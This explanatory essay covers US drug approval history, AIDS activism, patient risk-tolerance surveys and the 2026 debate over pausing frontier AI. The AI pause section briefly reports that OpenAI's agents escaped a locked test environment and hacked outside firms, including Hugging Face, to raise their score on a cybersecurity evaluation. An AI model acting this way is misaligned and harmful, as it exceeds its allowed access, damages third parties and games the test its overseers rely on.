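# Patient advocacy, faster access to treatments, and proposals to pause AI

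## Drug approval, patient groups and AI pauses: the basics

A patient group is an organisation that speaks for people with a disease or condition. Patients, relatives or professional staff may run it. Since the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, such groups have helped to rewrite the US rules on which medicines people may take and how soon. Those rules trade speed against safety, and the political debate over artificial intelligence (AI) now involves a similar trade-off. Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems want to slow the work down because they think it is dangerous, but they also expect these systems to cure diseases. If they are right on both counts, a slowdown would delay cures, and people who are ill would have a stake in the decision.

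### How a drug reaches patients

A new drug begins in the laboratory, where developers test a compound on cells and animals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in *The Drug Development Process* that this preclinical research is meant to answer basic questions about safety. Before giving the compound to people, the developer must file an application to start human trials. A textbook chapter, *Overview of Drug Development*, lists the application's three parts: the drug's composition and manufacture, the results of the preclinical studies, and a protocol for the proposed trial. The FDA then has 30 days to impose a "clinical hold" if it has serious concerns. Otherwise, the trial may begin.

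Trials normally run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they test it in up to a few hundred patients, looking for side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers assign patients to the treatments at random, and in a "blinded" trial neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. Most drugs never complete all three phases. When one does, the company sends its data to the FDA, whose reviewers aim to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for a priority one. The agency continues to monitor drugs for harms after approving them.

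Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organisation, puts the average time from early laboratory discovery to approval at 8.5 years. Research and trials take up most of that time, and the FDA's review is a small part of it. The length of the trials depends a good deal on what the law requires a company to prove.

*A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (Bate, 2023) describes two disasters that led to stricter drug laws. In 1937 the drug company Massengill dissolved a new antibiotic in diethylene glycol, a sweet but poisonous syrup, and killed 105 Americans. The FDA could prosecute the firm only for mislabelling. A year later Congress required companies to test their products for safety before selling them. The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that a German manufacturer marketed from 1957 and promoted to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused about 8,000 birth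 defects in Europe. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because the safety reports did not satisfy her, but 17 American babies were born with defects after doctors used the drug experimentally.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The efficacy requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug's problem was safety and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the existing law. As Bate points out, the requirement would have made no difference to that case. It did greatly change how later drugs were tested, because the FDA now asked for "adequate and well-controlled" investigations. In practice this meant randomised, blinded, placebo-controlled trials measuring results that matter to patients, such as longer survival or better function. Two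 trials became the standard because a single one might mislead.

### False approvals and false rejections

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work or that harms people (a false approval), or hold back a drug that works, either permanently or for the years that further testing takes (a false rejection). Stricter standards of proof make false approvals less common and false rejections more common, unless companies also run larger trials, which cost more and usually take longer.

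Requiring two successful trials instead of one reduces the chance of approving a worthless drug but raises the chance of missing one that works. By the usual statistical convention, a worthless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600. If a drug works and each trial is large enough to detect the benefit nine times out of ten, the drug will pass both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the chance of missing it rises from 10 per cent to 19. Even when a drug passes both, patients may have had to wait for the second trial.

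Bate, who favours faster approval, writes that the standard "massively increased" errors of this kind. By the arithmetic alone, they roughly double, so his stronger claim depends on also counting the harm from delay, which he does. He also cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that the 1962 requirement had caused far more sickness and death than it prevented. Bate thinks Peltzman is probably right, but concedes that nobody can measure the costs and benefits accurately.

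Part of the difficulty is that people harmed by a bad drug are easier to identify than people harmed by the late approval of a good one. Thalidomide, for example, caused recognisable injuries in children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. When a good drug is late, people die of the disease they already had, and their death certificates don't mention the delay. A drug that cuts deaths by a third would have saved about one in three of those who died waiting, but nobody can tell which ones. Statisticians can only estimate how many there were, and only once the drug has turned out to work.

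This asymmetry affects how officials behave. Bate observes that an FDA official who delays a drug may face criticism, while one who permits a second thalidomide can expect to lose their career. Patient groups change this balance because their members can say publicly, while they are still alive, that they are the ones waiting. But they cannot know that the drug they are waiting for works, and some who feel wronged by a delay will have been spared a useless or harmful treatment.

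### Three terms from the argument over speed

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys immune cells called T cells, and Bate describes how researchers came to accept a rising T-cell count as a sign that a patient would suffer fewer infections. They could count cells in a blood sample within months, instead of waiting for people to fall ill or die. In 1992 the FDA formalized this approach as accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, though the company must still prove that the drug helps patients.

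That proof comes from a confirmatory trial, a study done after early approval to check whether the drug helps patients. In 2008 the FDA gave early approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials showed no gain in survival, and in 2011 the agency withdrew approval for that use.

Expanded access is the use of an unapproved drug outside a trial, with the regulator's permission. In 1987, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a way for patients to take experimental treatments knowing what they were getting. Bate reports that the agency kept this route narrow to avoid undermining blinded trials. A patient who can get the drug on request has little reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo.

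### What patient groups do

Some patient groups fund research. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, for instance, funded early work on ivacaftor, which the FDA approved in 2012 as the first drug to treat an underlying cause of the disease. Others find volunteers for trials, as the Michael J. Fox Foundation has done for Parkinson's disease. This matters most when a disease has few patients, because a trial can fail if it has too few volunteers. Groups also send people to testify before the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts that hear from the public before voting on a drug, and lobby legislators for research money and rule changes.

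ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, did the most to establish this kind of politics. Its members had AIDS or had lost friends and relatives to it. *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation* (Stubblefield, 2026) lists their demands to the FDA: a shorter approval process, access to drugs that had come safely through phase 1, an end to placebo trials in dying patients, and trials that enrolled the full range of people with the disease. When an FDA official called it unethical to release AIDS drugs before proper evaluation, the activists replied that withholding them was unethical. They also learned enough of the science to debate it with the agency, and Stubblefield credits their success to that expertise as well as to their protests.

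The Reagan administration also wanted the FDA to regulate less strictly, but for the sake of the drug companies. In 1981 it had given the White House budget office power over the agency's regulations. The patient groups and the administration had little else in common, and Stubblefield carefully separates their motives. But a patient group can push in the same direction as an industry without being bought by it, and an observer may have trouble telling whether the group has been bought.

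### The AI pause in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the companies that build them. An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing these models, whether voluntary or required by law. Many people in the debate use the term more narrowly, keeping "pause" for a complete stop and calling a slowdown "pacing", so the same person can reject a pause and still ask for slower development.

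The idea of pausing AI development first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In the summer of 2026 the idea came up again, this time from inside the companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment. They had hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

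A week later, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reporters disagreed about what the signatories wanted. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a demand to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, fits Nolan's narrower reading because it places the need for pacing "at some point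 in the future".

By September one of the signatories, Amodei (2026), had dropped the "if" and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators within each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then between governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

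The essay opens with medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he has survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. One of the best-known arguments for slowing down therefore already includes the patient's argument for speed, and Amodei does not think that the patient's argument defeats the case for slowing down.

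On 30 November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a slowdown backed by legislation. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research at the company continued. The halts at both companies were thus temporary and self-imposed, not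 a general stop.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, and to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. Hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

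President Donald Trump has opposed efforts to regulate AI. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported that he said in September that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" to manage with care, but that the United States would oppose anything to "control and stifle" it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). His administration relies instead on a voluntary accord with six technology companies. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced limits how fast the companies may develop new models. Congress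 may be more receptive. The Business Times judged safety legislation more likely after sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections.

Some proposals to pause AI include a scientific-AI exemption, which would let AI for research and medicine continue. The exemption usually covers only systems that are narrow, meaning built for a limited kind of task, or non-agentic, meaning that they do not pursue goals through long chains of action with little supervision.

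Patient groups might oppose an AI pause on behalf of people waiting for treatments that AI might bring sooner, or they might accept a pause that exempted scientific AI. AI developers who wanted to escape regulation might also be able to enlist patient groups against a pause.

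## How patients weigh earlier access against safety

Patient groups mostly campaign for speed, but whether speed is good for a patient depends on the disease and on the drug. A short calculation captures the choice. Let p be the chance that an unproven drug works, B the benefit to the patient if it does, and H the harm if it does not. Taking the drug early is worth it when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

B is the benefit of having the drug now instead of after the trials. It is small for a patient who can comfortably wait three years for the results, but for one who would die before then, it is the drug's entire benefit. H includes side effects and anything else the patient gives up, such as money or the chance to try another treatment. It includes only harm to the person who takes the drug, so a technology that endangers people who are not patients would need another term.

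Under the same rule, the patient should take the drug if its chance of working is above the break-even point, H / (B + H).

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug has a 20 per cent chance of working. If it doesn't work, it kills one in ten patients soon after their first dose.

One patient has a year to live, and the drug would add two years if it worked, so B is 24 months. H is a one-in-ten chance of losing 12 months, which averages 1.2 months. The left side of the rule is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 months and the right side is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 months, so this patient should take the drug, with an expected gain of nearly four months. Taking it would be worthwhile as long as its chance of working was above about 5 per cent.

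Another patient has a mild chronic disease and 30 years to live. Relief from the symptoms would be worth as much to this patient as an extra year of life, so B is 12 months. A one-in-ten chance of losing 30 years is an average loss of 36 months. The left side is then 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months and the right side is 0.8 × 36 = 28.8 months, so this patient should refuse the drug unless its chance of working rises to at least 75 per cent. The drug and its odds are the same in both cases, but the dying patient has more to gain and much less to lose.

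The calculation for patients as a group includes a third term, the evidence that future patients lose when early access weakens a trial. Suppose 1,000 dying patients get the drug early and expect to gain 3.84 months each, or 3,840 months in total. Because they can get the drug from their doctors, fewer of them join the trial, and it takes a year longer to show whether the drug works. During that year, another 5,000 people reach the same stage of the disease and take the drug without knowing the result. They lose nothing by this if the drug works, but if it doesn't, each loses 1.2 months that a timely result would have spared them. With an 80% chance that the drug doesn't work, the expected loss is 5,000 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 4,800 months, which leaves the group 960 months worse off. With these numbers, early access does more harm than good once more than four later patients take the drug without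 a trial result for every patient who got it early.

Nobody knows in advance how much early access will harm later patients by weakening a drug's trial. The harm may be close to zero if the drug goes only to people who are too ill to join the trial, and very large if the trial collapses. AIDS activists disagreed about it. It falls mostly on strangers, including people who do not yet know that they will be ill, so an individual patient can leave it out of the decision without making a mistake. A patient group has less excuse for leaving it out, because it claims to speak for everyone with the disease, including people who will have it next year.

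### A different standard of proof for each disease

Regulators face a similar trade-off when they decide how much evidence to require. Conventionally, an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what the figure would be if regulators set it to minimise harm to patients.

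They scored the harm to patients from each of the regulator's two possible errors. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects without helping them. They scored this harm at 0.07 per patient for every disease, using US data on the harm that medical treatment does. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with their disease, so they set this score equal to the disease's severity, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). To estimate severity, they added the deaths a disease caused in 2010 to the years people spent disabled by it, weighted by how bad the disability was, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

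The trial itself also has a cost. If the drug is useless, the participants who receive it suffer the side effects. If it works, every extra participant delays it for everyone else. Giving each candidate drug an even chance of working, the expected cost is

½ × (N × c₁ × α + n × c₁) + ½ × (N × c₂ × β + n × γ × N × c₂)

where N is the number of people with the disease, n the number of participants in each half of the trial, c₁ the cost of side effects and c₂ the severity of the disease. α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a working drug fails. The constant γ, which they set at 0.00004, turns each extra participant into a small delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo then found the trial size and pass mark that make the total as small as possible.

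In the solution, the regulator approves a drug once the trial results put its chance of working above c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), the same break-even formula that applies to the patient's own choice. This threshold is 9 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 58 per cent for prostate cancer.

| Disease | Severity | Recommended chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
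| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The analysis covered 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. The recommended figure is looser than 2.5 per cent for 20 of them and stricter for the other five, which include some very common conditions, such as diabetes and breast cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

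The figure for HIV/AIDS is almost exactly the conventional one. The data come from 2010, when effective drugs had already made the disease far less deadly, and the severity score accounts for existing treatment. The same method would presumably have produced a much looser standard in the 1980s, when the activists were asking for one.

Critics of the FDA welcomed the paper. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market advocacy outlet FEE, used it to argue that the agency is far too conservative and that sick people are dying as a result. That reflects only half of the finding, since Montazerhodjat and Lo also think the FDA is too lenient on milder diseases. They call it "uninformed and vacuous" to accuse the agency of either fault without specifying the burden of the disease.

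Montazerhodjat and Lo's figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on their assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. They report that if 60 per cent work, the recommended figure rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. With everything else unchanged, their equations give about 11 per cent if three candidates in ten work, and about 4 per cent if only one in ten does, which is not far from the convention. They defend the assumption by citing equipoise, the principle that a trial is ethical only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better. But doctors can be in real doubt about a drug without thinking its chances are even. If only one candidate in ten worked and the regulator still applied the 27.9 per cent standard, about seven in ten of the drugs it approved would be useless.

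The model also uses a single figure for side effects, which cannot be right for both a cancer drug and a blood-pressure pill. Its severity scores are averages, so a man dying of prostate cancer counts as a mild case because most men with the disease are not dying of it. The model also omits part of the lost-evidence term. It counts the side effects of a false approval, but not the harm of a better drug arriving late because patients and doctors have settled for a useless one.

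The FDA has since moved some way towards this kind of reasoning. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the agency's draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which start with a stated probability that a drug works and update it as results come in. In some contexts, a company and the agency may agree on a design that does not follow the usual false-positive rate, if the company justifies the design by other measures and tests it against many scenarios. This would allow, but not require, a looser standard for a lethal disease.

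### How researchers measure the risk patients will accept

Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that patient groups should sit on an advisory board and put their own figures on the two errors. One group, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, had already begun to collect such figures. It represents American families affected by Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that weakens boys' muscles. Most boys with the disease lose the ability to walk in their teens, and on average they die in their twenties.

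The group led a survey of 119 parents and guardians, which Peay, Hollin and colleagues (2014) reported in *A Community-Engaged Approach to Quantifying Caregiver Preferences for the Benefits and Risks*. Each respondent saw 18 hypothetical treatments and picked the best and worst feature of each. A feature's score was the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Stopping the progress of muscle weakness scored 0.88 and slowing it scored 0.80, while five extra years of life scored 0.46. A raised risk of dangerous heart rhythms and sudden death scored −0.79, and a raised risk of a disabling stroke scored −0.72.

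A treatment that stopped the weakness but carried the heart risk therefore has a slightly positive score of 0.09, and adding the stroke risk takes it well below zero. Peay and colleagues concluded that parents would accept one serious risk, but not both, for a drug that preserved muscle function without lengthening life. Because extra years scored low, measuring B by survival alone in the access calculation would miss much of what these families wanted.

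Knowing more about a drug accounted for 2.3 per cent of the weight in parents' choices in the survey, the least of the six attributes. This attribute covered only up to two years of tracking data on a drug that the FDA had already approved for children like theirs. The survey did not measure whether parents would accept a delay so that a trial could produce an answer for other people's children, so the low weight does not show that they are indifferent to lost evidence.

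These scores rank the features of a treatment but do not measure how large a risk people would take. Researchers measure that as the maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of a particular harm that someone will accept in return for a particular benefit. Peay, Fischer and colleagues (2021) used one method, the threshold technique, in *Patients’ and caregivers’ maximum acceptable risk of death for non-curative gene therapy*. They described an imaginary gene therapy that would slow Duchenne for about ten years without curing it, and asked respondents whether they would accept it if it killed 1 person in 2,000 within a week. Anyone who said yes faced the same question at 10 in 2,000, then 20, then 200. Someone who accepts 20 and refuses 200 has a maximum between 1 and 10 per cent, and a statistical model estimates the average maximum from all these ranges.

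In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in several ways, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. As a made-up example, suppose an extra year without disease adds 2 points to a treatment's score and every 10 percentage points of side-effect risk subtracts half a point. People would then accept 40 percentage points of extra risk for the year. *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer* used this method and found that Japanese patients would accept a 40 per cent risk of serious side effects to go from one disease-free year to two, and a 72 per cent risk to go from one to three.

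In the 2021 Duchenne study, 285 caregivers and 35 adult patients answered the threshold questions. On average, they would accept a 3.5 per cent risk of death for gene therapy taken now. This rose to 4.4 per cent in the last year of walking well, and to 6.3 per cent in the last year of being able to lift the arms to the mouth. For a newborn, caregivers would accept 2.1 per cent, and about a third of them would accept no risk. Respondents accepted more risk when the patient had less to lose, as the access calculation predicts.

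A repeat of the survey in 2023, with 263 participants from the United States, Britain and elsewhere, produced similar results. *Re-evaluating acceptable risk of death from gene therapy* (Peay, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average risk of death participants would accept ranged from 2.4 per cent for treating newborns to 5.4 per cent for treatment in the last year a patient could lift their hands to their mouth. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy sent the American data to the FDA in May 2023, when an advisory committee was reviewing Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne, according to the group's *Newly Published Study Evaluates Patients’ and Caregivers’ Acceptable Risk from Gene Therapy* (2025).

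Patients' tolerance for risk also differs between diseases. *Different diseases, different needs* used threshold questions to ask people with inherited metabolic disorders about gene therapy. When the questions concerned mild side effects, 80 per cent of people with type 1 Gaucher disease chose their current treatment every time, while 71 per cent of the men with Fabry disease, a group of only 17, chose gene therapy every time. This is probably because existing treatment works well for most people with type 1 Gaucher disease and less well for men with Fabry disease.

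### How far to trust the answers

All these surveys specify what the treatment will do. The Duchenne vignette described the benefit as the average experience of 2,000 people who had used the therapy, so respondents had little reason to doubt that it worked. Patients seeking early access lack that assurance. A family that would accept a 3.5 per cent risk of death for a benefit they can count on should, to be consistent, accept only about 0.7 per cent for a drug with a one-in-five chance of providing it.

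Hope can distort this sum. If the family believes that the chance is three in five, the risk they will accept triples to 2.1 per cent, though the drug is the same. People who are ill have obvious reasons to overestimate p, and those in clinical trials may also do so because of what bioethicists call the "therapeutic misconception", the common belief that researchers run a trial to treat the people in it, when its purpose is to find out whether the treatment works. Professionals can encourage this optimism too. *Preferences for gene therapy in Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Desmet, Van Haesendonck and colleagues, 2025), a study of what families want from such treatments, calls them "promising" in its abstract.

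Overestimating p does not always lead to the wrong decision. In the worked example, the dying patient should take the drug if its chance of working is above a break-even point of about 5 per cent. A patient who believes the chance is 60 per cent when it is really 20 is still right to take it. Overestimating p leads to the wrong decision only when the true chance is below the break-even point and the believed chance is above it. This can happen to a dying patient who is offered a drug with almost no evidence that it works, but it can happen much more easily to people with less severe diseases, because their break-even point is higher.

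Survey respondents may also differ from other patients. In the 2014 study, 92 per cent of respondents were white, nearly half had household incomes above $100,000, and a third had a child who had taken part in a clinical trial. The 2021 study recruited through the patient group's own registry. Families like these may be more willing than most to try new treatments, although the 2014 respondents scored lower on a test of risk-taking than a comparison group of physicians. The 2021 study also raises concerns about conflicts of interest, because Pfizer and Solid Biosciences, which were both developing gene therapies for Duchenne, supported the research programme behind it and employed several of its authors.

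The averages also call for some caution because the 2021 questions included no risks between 1 and 10 per cent. Every average above 1 per cent therefore depends on the model's estimate for that range. Respondents differed considerably. About 9 per cent of caregivers would accept no risk of death for treatment now, while roughly 35 per cent of all respondents would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more in the last year before losing the ability to lift the arms. Early access lets each family make its own choice, but it may delay the trial results that the cautious families are waiting for.

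Most respondents in the Duchenne studies were parents, but their children would bear the risk of dying from the treatment. In 2021 Peay and colleagues found no significant difference between caregivers and adults with the disease, but their study included only 35 such adults and could have missed quite a large difference. Those adults were also 27 years old on average, so their answers do not represent the views of young children. Some of them saw the choice differently than a parent might. One wrote that walking was not essential to a valuable life. Another said that dying did not concern him, but that gene therapy might rule out every later drug. *Patient Preferences in Neuromuscular Diseases*, a survey of 270 people affected by two other muscle diseases, found that caregivers put more weight on improving cognition than patients did.

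Accepting a risk is also easier in a questionnaire than in a hospital. In March 2025 a 16-year-old who had received Elevidys died of liver failure. Healthcare Brew's *Duchenne community mourns patient death, but largely stands behind Elevidys gene therapy* (2025) reported the following month that most families still supported the treatment, even though its makers had halted three European trials at the regulator's request. This fits families' earlier survey answers, but support after a single death is weak evidence of how they would behave if the treatment killed three or four children in every hundred.

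### Whether regulators' weights are any more neutral

The regulator's figures also express a judgement about which errors matter most, so someone who distrusts patients' figures for these reasons would not avoid such judgements by leaving the weighing to the regulator. It is not clear where the regulator's judgement came from. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that the 2.5 per cent convention and the usual standard for detecting a working drug came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A factory that rejects a good component loses the price of that component, which is a poor guide to the harm of rejecting a good cancer drug.

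Montazerhodjat and Lo also used their model to find the disease for which a conventional trial would be the best choice. For a trial with a 2.5 per cent false-positive rate and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working drug, the disease would affect about 17,500 Americans and have a severity of 0.02, less than half that of prostate cancer. No disease on their list is both that rare and that mild. The fear of blame that Bate describes may also lead officials to favour conventional trials, and that fear reflects the risk to the official rather than to patients.

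This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the current standard is neutral, but it doesn't show that patients' figures should replace that standard throughout the calculation. Patients have the better claim to set B and H, since they know what it would mean to lose the use of their arms and they bear the harm if the drug fails. They have no special knowledge of p, which depends on the evidence about the drug and not on how much anyone needs it. Surveys about a person's own treatment also don't measure what future patients lose when a trial fails. A regulator has good reason to let patients decide how much risk is worth taking, while using its own estimate of whether the drug works and requiring a trial that will eventually settle the question.

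## How AIDS activists won faster access and then split over evidence

AIDS activists first demanded that the FDA let dying people take unproven drugs. By 1994, some of them were asking the agency to keep a promising drug off the market until its maker had planned a trial that could show whether it worked. They had changed their minds after seeing how little anyone learned about the drugs they had already won access to.

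### The demonstration and the handbook

In 1988 the only approved drug against HIV was AZT, which many patients could not tolerate. A year earlier, the FDA had created a way for patients to get unapproved drugs. *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) reports that by July 1988 the agency had granted only one of four requests to use it for AIDS-related drugs. Patients smuggled in medicines from abroad and sold them to one another through "buyers clubs". That July the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, agreed to let people import small amounts for their own use, but ACT UP kept planning to shut down the agency's headquarters.

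The demonstration took place in Rockville, Maryland, on 11 October 1988. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500. *Impure Science* (Epstein 1996), a sociologist's history of AIDS research, puts it at more than a thousand. Protesters lay on the ground holding mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Police arrested 176 of them, according to the press count that Grossman cites, and about 550 FDA employees stayed away from work. The protesters wanted access to drugs after phase 1, an end to placebo trials, freedom for people in trials to take medicines that prevent the infections AIDS brings on, and insurance coverage for experimental drugs.

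The organisers had also written a 35-page handbook on how the FDA approved drugs and what was wrong with the process. When they met agency officials two weeks later, they set aside their theatrical protest tactics and brought a short list of points chosen for that meeting. They had mostly taught themselves this material, with some coaching from biostatisticians, though many activists were already well educated. Epstein reports a survey of 413 members of the New York chapter in which 35 per cent had done some postgraduate study.

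The activists soon found that the FDA was only part of the problem. The AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a research network, decided which drugs to test and how, and its committees met in private. Many of its researchers did not want activists at the meetings. One asked how researchers could hold a serious discussion with somebody who believed in the latest fashionable remedy. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute that funded the network, was less worried. After a year of pressure, including a demonstration by a thousand people at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990, he opened the meetings and gave 22 community representatives a committee seat each.

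### The parallel track

Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, thought wide access to unproven drugs would slow or stop the trials. Martin Delaney, director of the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that the trials were already failing because patients had no other way to get the drugs. People bribed their way into studies, shared pills so that each had a better chance of getting some of the drug, and dropped out if they learned they were on placebo. Delaney argued that if patients could get the drug elsewhere, those who still volunteered would follow the rules.

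Jim Eigo of ACT UP had proposed a version of this idea to Fauci's institute in April 1988. Under his "parallel track", a company would supply a drug, from the start of its phase 2 trials, to people who could not join those trials and had no other treatment. Fauci at first shared scientists' usual view that nothing should compete with a trial. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi 1991), which draws on interviews with the participants, describes how conversations with activists persuaded Fauci that a track limited to these patients would not compete. He endorsed the parallel track in a speech in June 1989 without warning the FDA, which had the legal power to decide.

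The first drug to go through this process was ddI, made by Bristol-Myers. In September 1989 the government announced three trials for 2,600 patients. The company would also give ddI to people who could not enter a trial and who either could not tolerate AZT or were getting worse on it. About 16,000 people eventually took ddI outside the trials, according to Harrington (1996), a history of these years by an ACT UP member who took part in them.

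Within two months the free programme was filling quickly and the trials were not. Some researchers blamed the parallel track. Activists replied that the ACTG had always been slow to recruit, and Bristol-Myers said the trials could not take the people who were receiving its drug. Levi found little hard data to settle this, because nobody had set up a system to evaluate the programme. The main trial did finish, so in this case early access did not destroy the evidence that later patients needed, though it may have delayed it. Harrington came to think that a much larger trial would have made the parallel track unnecessary and produced an answer in six months instead of three years. But such a trial would have kept many participants on AZT after it had stopped helping them.

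### Who changed the FDA

Participants at a Johns Hopkins event in 2018, thirty years after the demonstration, disagreed about who deserved the credit. David Kessler, who succeeded Young as commissioner, seemed to suggest that the FDA would eventually have approved life-saving drugs without the activists. Peter Staley of ACT UP complained afterwards that Kessler had left them out of the history, noting that Kessler arrived after many of the reforms and had not mentioned the parallel track, which ACT UP designed. This account comes from a blogger for POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, who sided with Staley and only paraphrased Kessler.

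A third explanation is that Republican administrations wanted weaker drug regulation anyway. The FDA had proposed formal rules on treating patients with unapproved drugs in 1983, four years before ACT UP existed. In 1988 it agreed to consider approving drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2, at the urging of a deregulation task force led by Vice President George Bush. The conservative Heritage Foundation went further in *Red Tape for the Dying*, which proposed ending the FDA's power to block new drugs. An AIDS newsletter recommended the report. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP's New York chapter, recalled that the activists worried about helping the deregulators but carried on anyway.

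The political climate helps to explain why the activists met so little resistance from the top, but not why the reforms took the form they did. Levi traces the parallel track from Eigo's proposal to Fauci's speech, and describes Fauci and Young as competing for the activists' support. Grossman concludes that US drug regulation would now be very different without the activists. He adds that their ambivalence about sacrificing good data helped to prevent a more radical dismantling of the FDA's powers. Kessler may be right that the drugs would have come eventually, but the dispute in 1988 was about how long they should take.

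### ddI, ddC and the T-cell count

The parallel track gave people a drug free of charge while its trials went on. Activists also wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, so that companies could sell them and insurers would pay. But the agency judged an AIDS drug by counting deaths and serious infections, which took years. The activists proposed that it instead count CD4 cells, the T cells that HIV destroys.

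Nobody doubted that a falling CD4 count predicted illness, but Susan Ellenberg, a government statistician, objected that a good predictor of illness is not necessarily a good measure of whether a drug works. FDA officials cited certain heart drugs that had improved the accepted markers of heart disease but tripled the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest. Project Inform replied by asking how much anyone needs to know about combustion when the house is burning down.

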